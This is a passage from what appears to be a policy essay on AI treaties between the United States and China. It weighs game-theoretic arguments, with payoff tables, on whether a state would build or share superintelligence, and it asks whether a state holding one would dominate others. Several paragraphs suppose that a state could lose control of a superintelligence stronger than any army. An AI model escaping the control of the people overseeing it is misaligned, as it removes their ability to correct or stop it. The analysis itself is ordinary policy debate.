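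A leading state's own laws might also make breaking the treaty politically harder. The United States could give Congress more say over the use of force, so that a president who attacked without its approval would face opposition at home. Such a law would have to be worded to cover attacks with AI-designed weapons. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Voters might also forgive a broken promise to a foreign rival if they thought their own country had gained from it. China has no legislature independent enough to constrain its leaders in this way.

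### The trust-dilemma argument

A leading state might restrain itself if it saw that building superintelligence was against its own interests. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that a race to build it would be self-defeating. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, its makers might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

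Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in their example.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
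| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

(The original table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.)

If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. States would need only a little trust in each other, so imperfect inspections could be enough. Katzke and Futerman think that the prospect of war might then be enough to enforce a treaty, without any plan to bomb data centres.

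This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for being the only state to build superintelligence. That payoff is low because the project is so dangerous, and it rises as a government becomes more confident that it can control what it builds. Suppose that sole possession of a controlled superintelligence is worth 20 to the government, losing control is worth nothing, and the other payoffs stay the same.

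| Government's confidence that it can keep control | Value of building alone | Trust in the other state needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 11% |
| 40% | 8 | 33% |
| 45% | 9 | 50% |
| 50% or more | 10 or more | No amount is enough |

Once its confidence is above 50 per cent, the government is in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by building, however trustworthy the other state is.

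Even a purely defensive state may build a superintelligence, as another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. They could reply that the states in their model want security, not dominance, so building alone should never be worth more to them than mutual restraint. But in the example, the United States can't be sure that China will also hold back. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build a superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It is 90 per cent sure that it could control one, so it builds, accepting a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one.

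Better inspections could change that decision by convincing the United States that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent. But if the United States became 99 per cent confident that it could control its own AI, inspections would have to convince it that the chance was below 1 per cent. Progress in controlling AI, though otherwise desirable, could therefore make a treaty harder to keep. Mistaken confidence would have the same effect.

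The argument is weaker still after a state has built a superintelligence that it believes it controls. The state no longer fears losing control, and its rivals may no longer be able to attack. The danger to democracy remains, but the leaders who would gain the power may not see it as a danger. The trust dilemma is therefore a reason to keep the promise not to build, but almost no reason to keep the promise to share. Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when the states' survival is at stake.

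### Would domination be worth the cost?

A government that controlled a superintelligence might leave other countries alone because ruling them was not worth the trouble. The optimistic case in Forethought's plan is that the United States could become as rich and secure as it liked without conquering anyone. If it gave up the option of conquest, other countries would trade with it and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Delaney points out that a confrontation would take resources from a fast-growing economy, which also favours restraint. Patell and Guest add that a country might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, though they doubt this would be enough to make a promise credible.

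All of these deterrents could weaken as the lead grew. If subduing other countries cost 5 per cent of the leading state's output today, the same effort would cost 0.5 per cent after its economy had grown tenfold. Its rivals' weapons would become less dangerous, and it would have less need of their trade or good opinion. A state with an overwhelming advantage could, by definition, dominate others with negligible effort or risk. American restraint during the atomic monopoly is weak evidence that such a state would hold back, because a war would still have brought the United States heavy losses.

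The rewards of conquest would shrink too. If the rest of the world came to produce only 5 per cent of global output, the leading state would gain little by taking it. Fear might then be a stronger motive than greed. Patell and Guest consider a government worried that restraint would give a rival time to build its own superintelligence and erase the lead. They also point out that other states might need restraint to last only until they caught up, but a frightened leader would be trying to stop them from catching up.

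Such a government might insist only on controlling every chip factory and large data centre in the world, without annexing any other state. It could justify this by the treaty's own ban on building superintelligence. The state that had broken the ban would then permanently inspect all the others.
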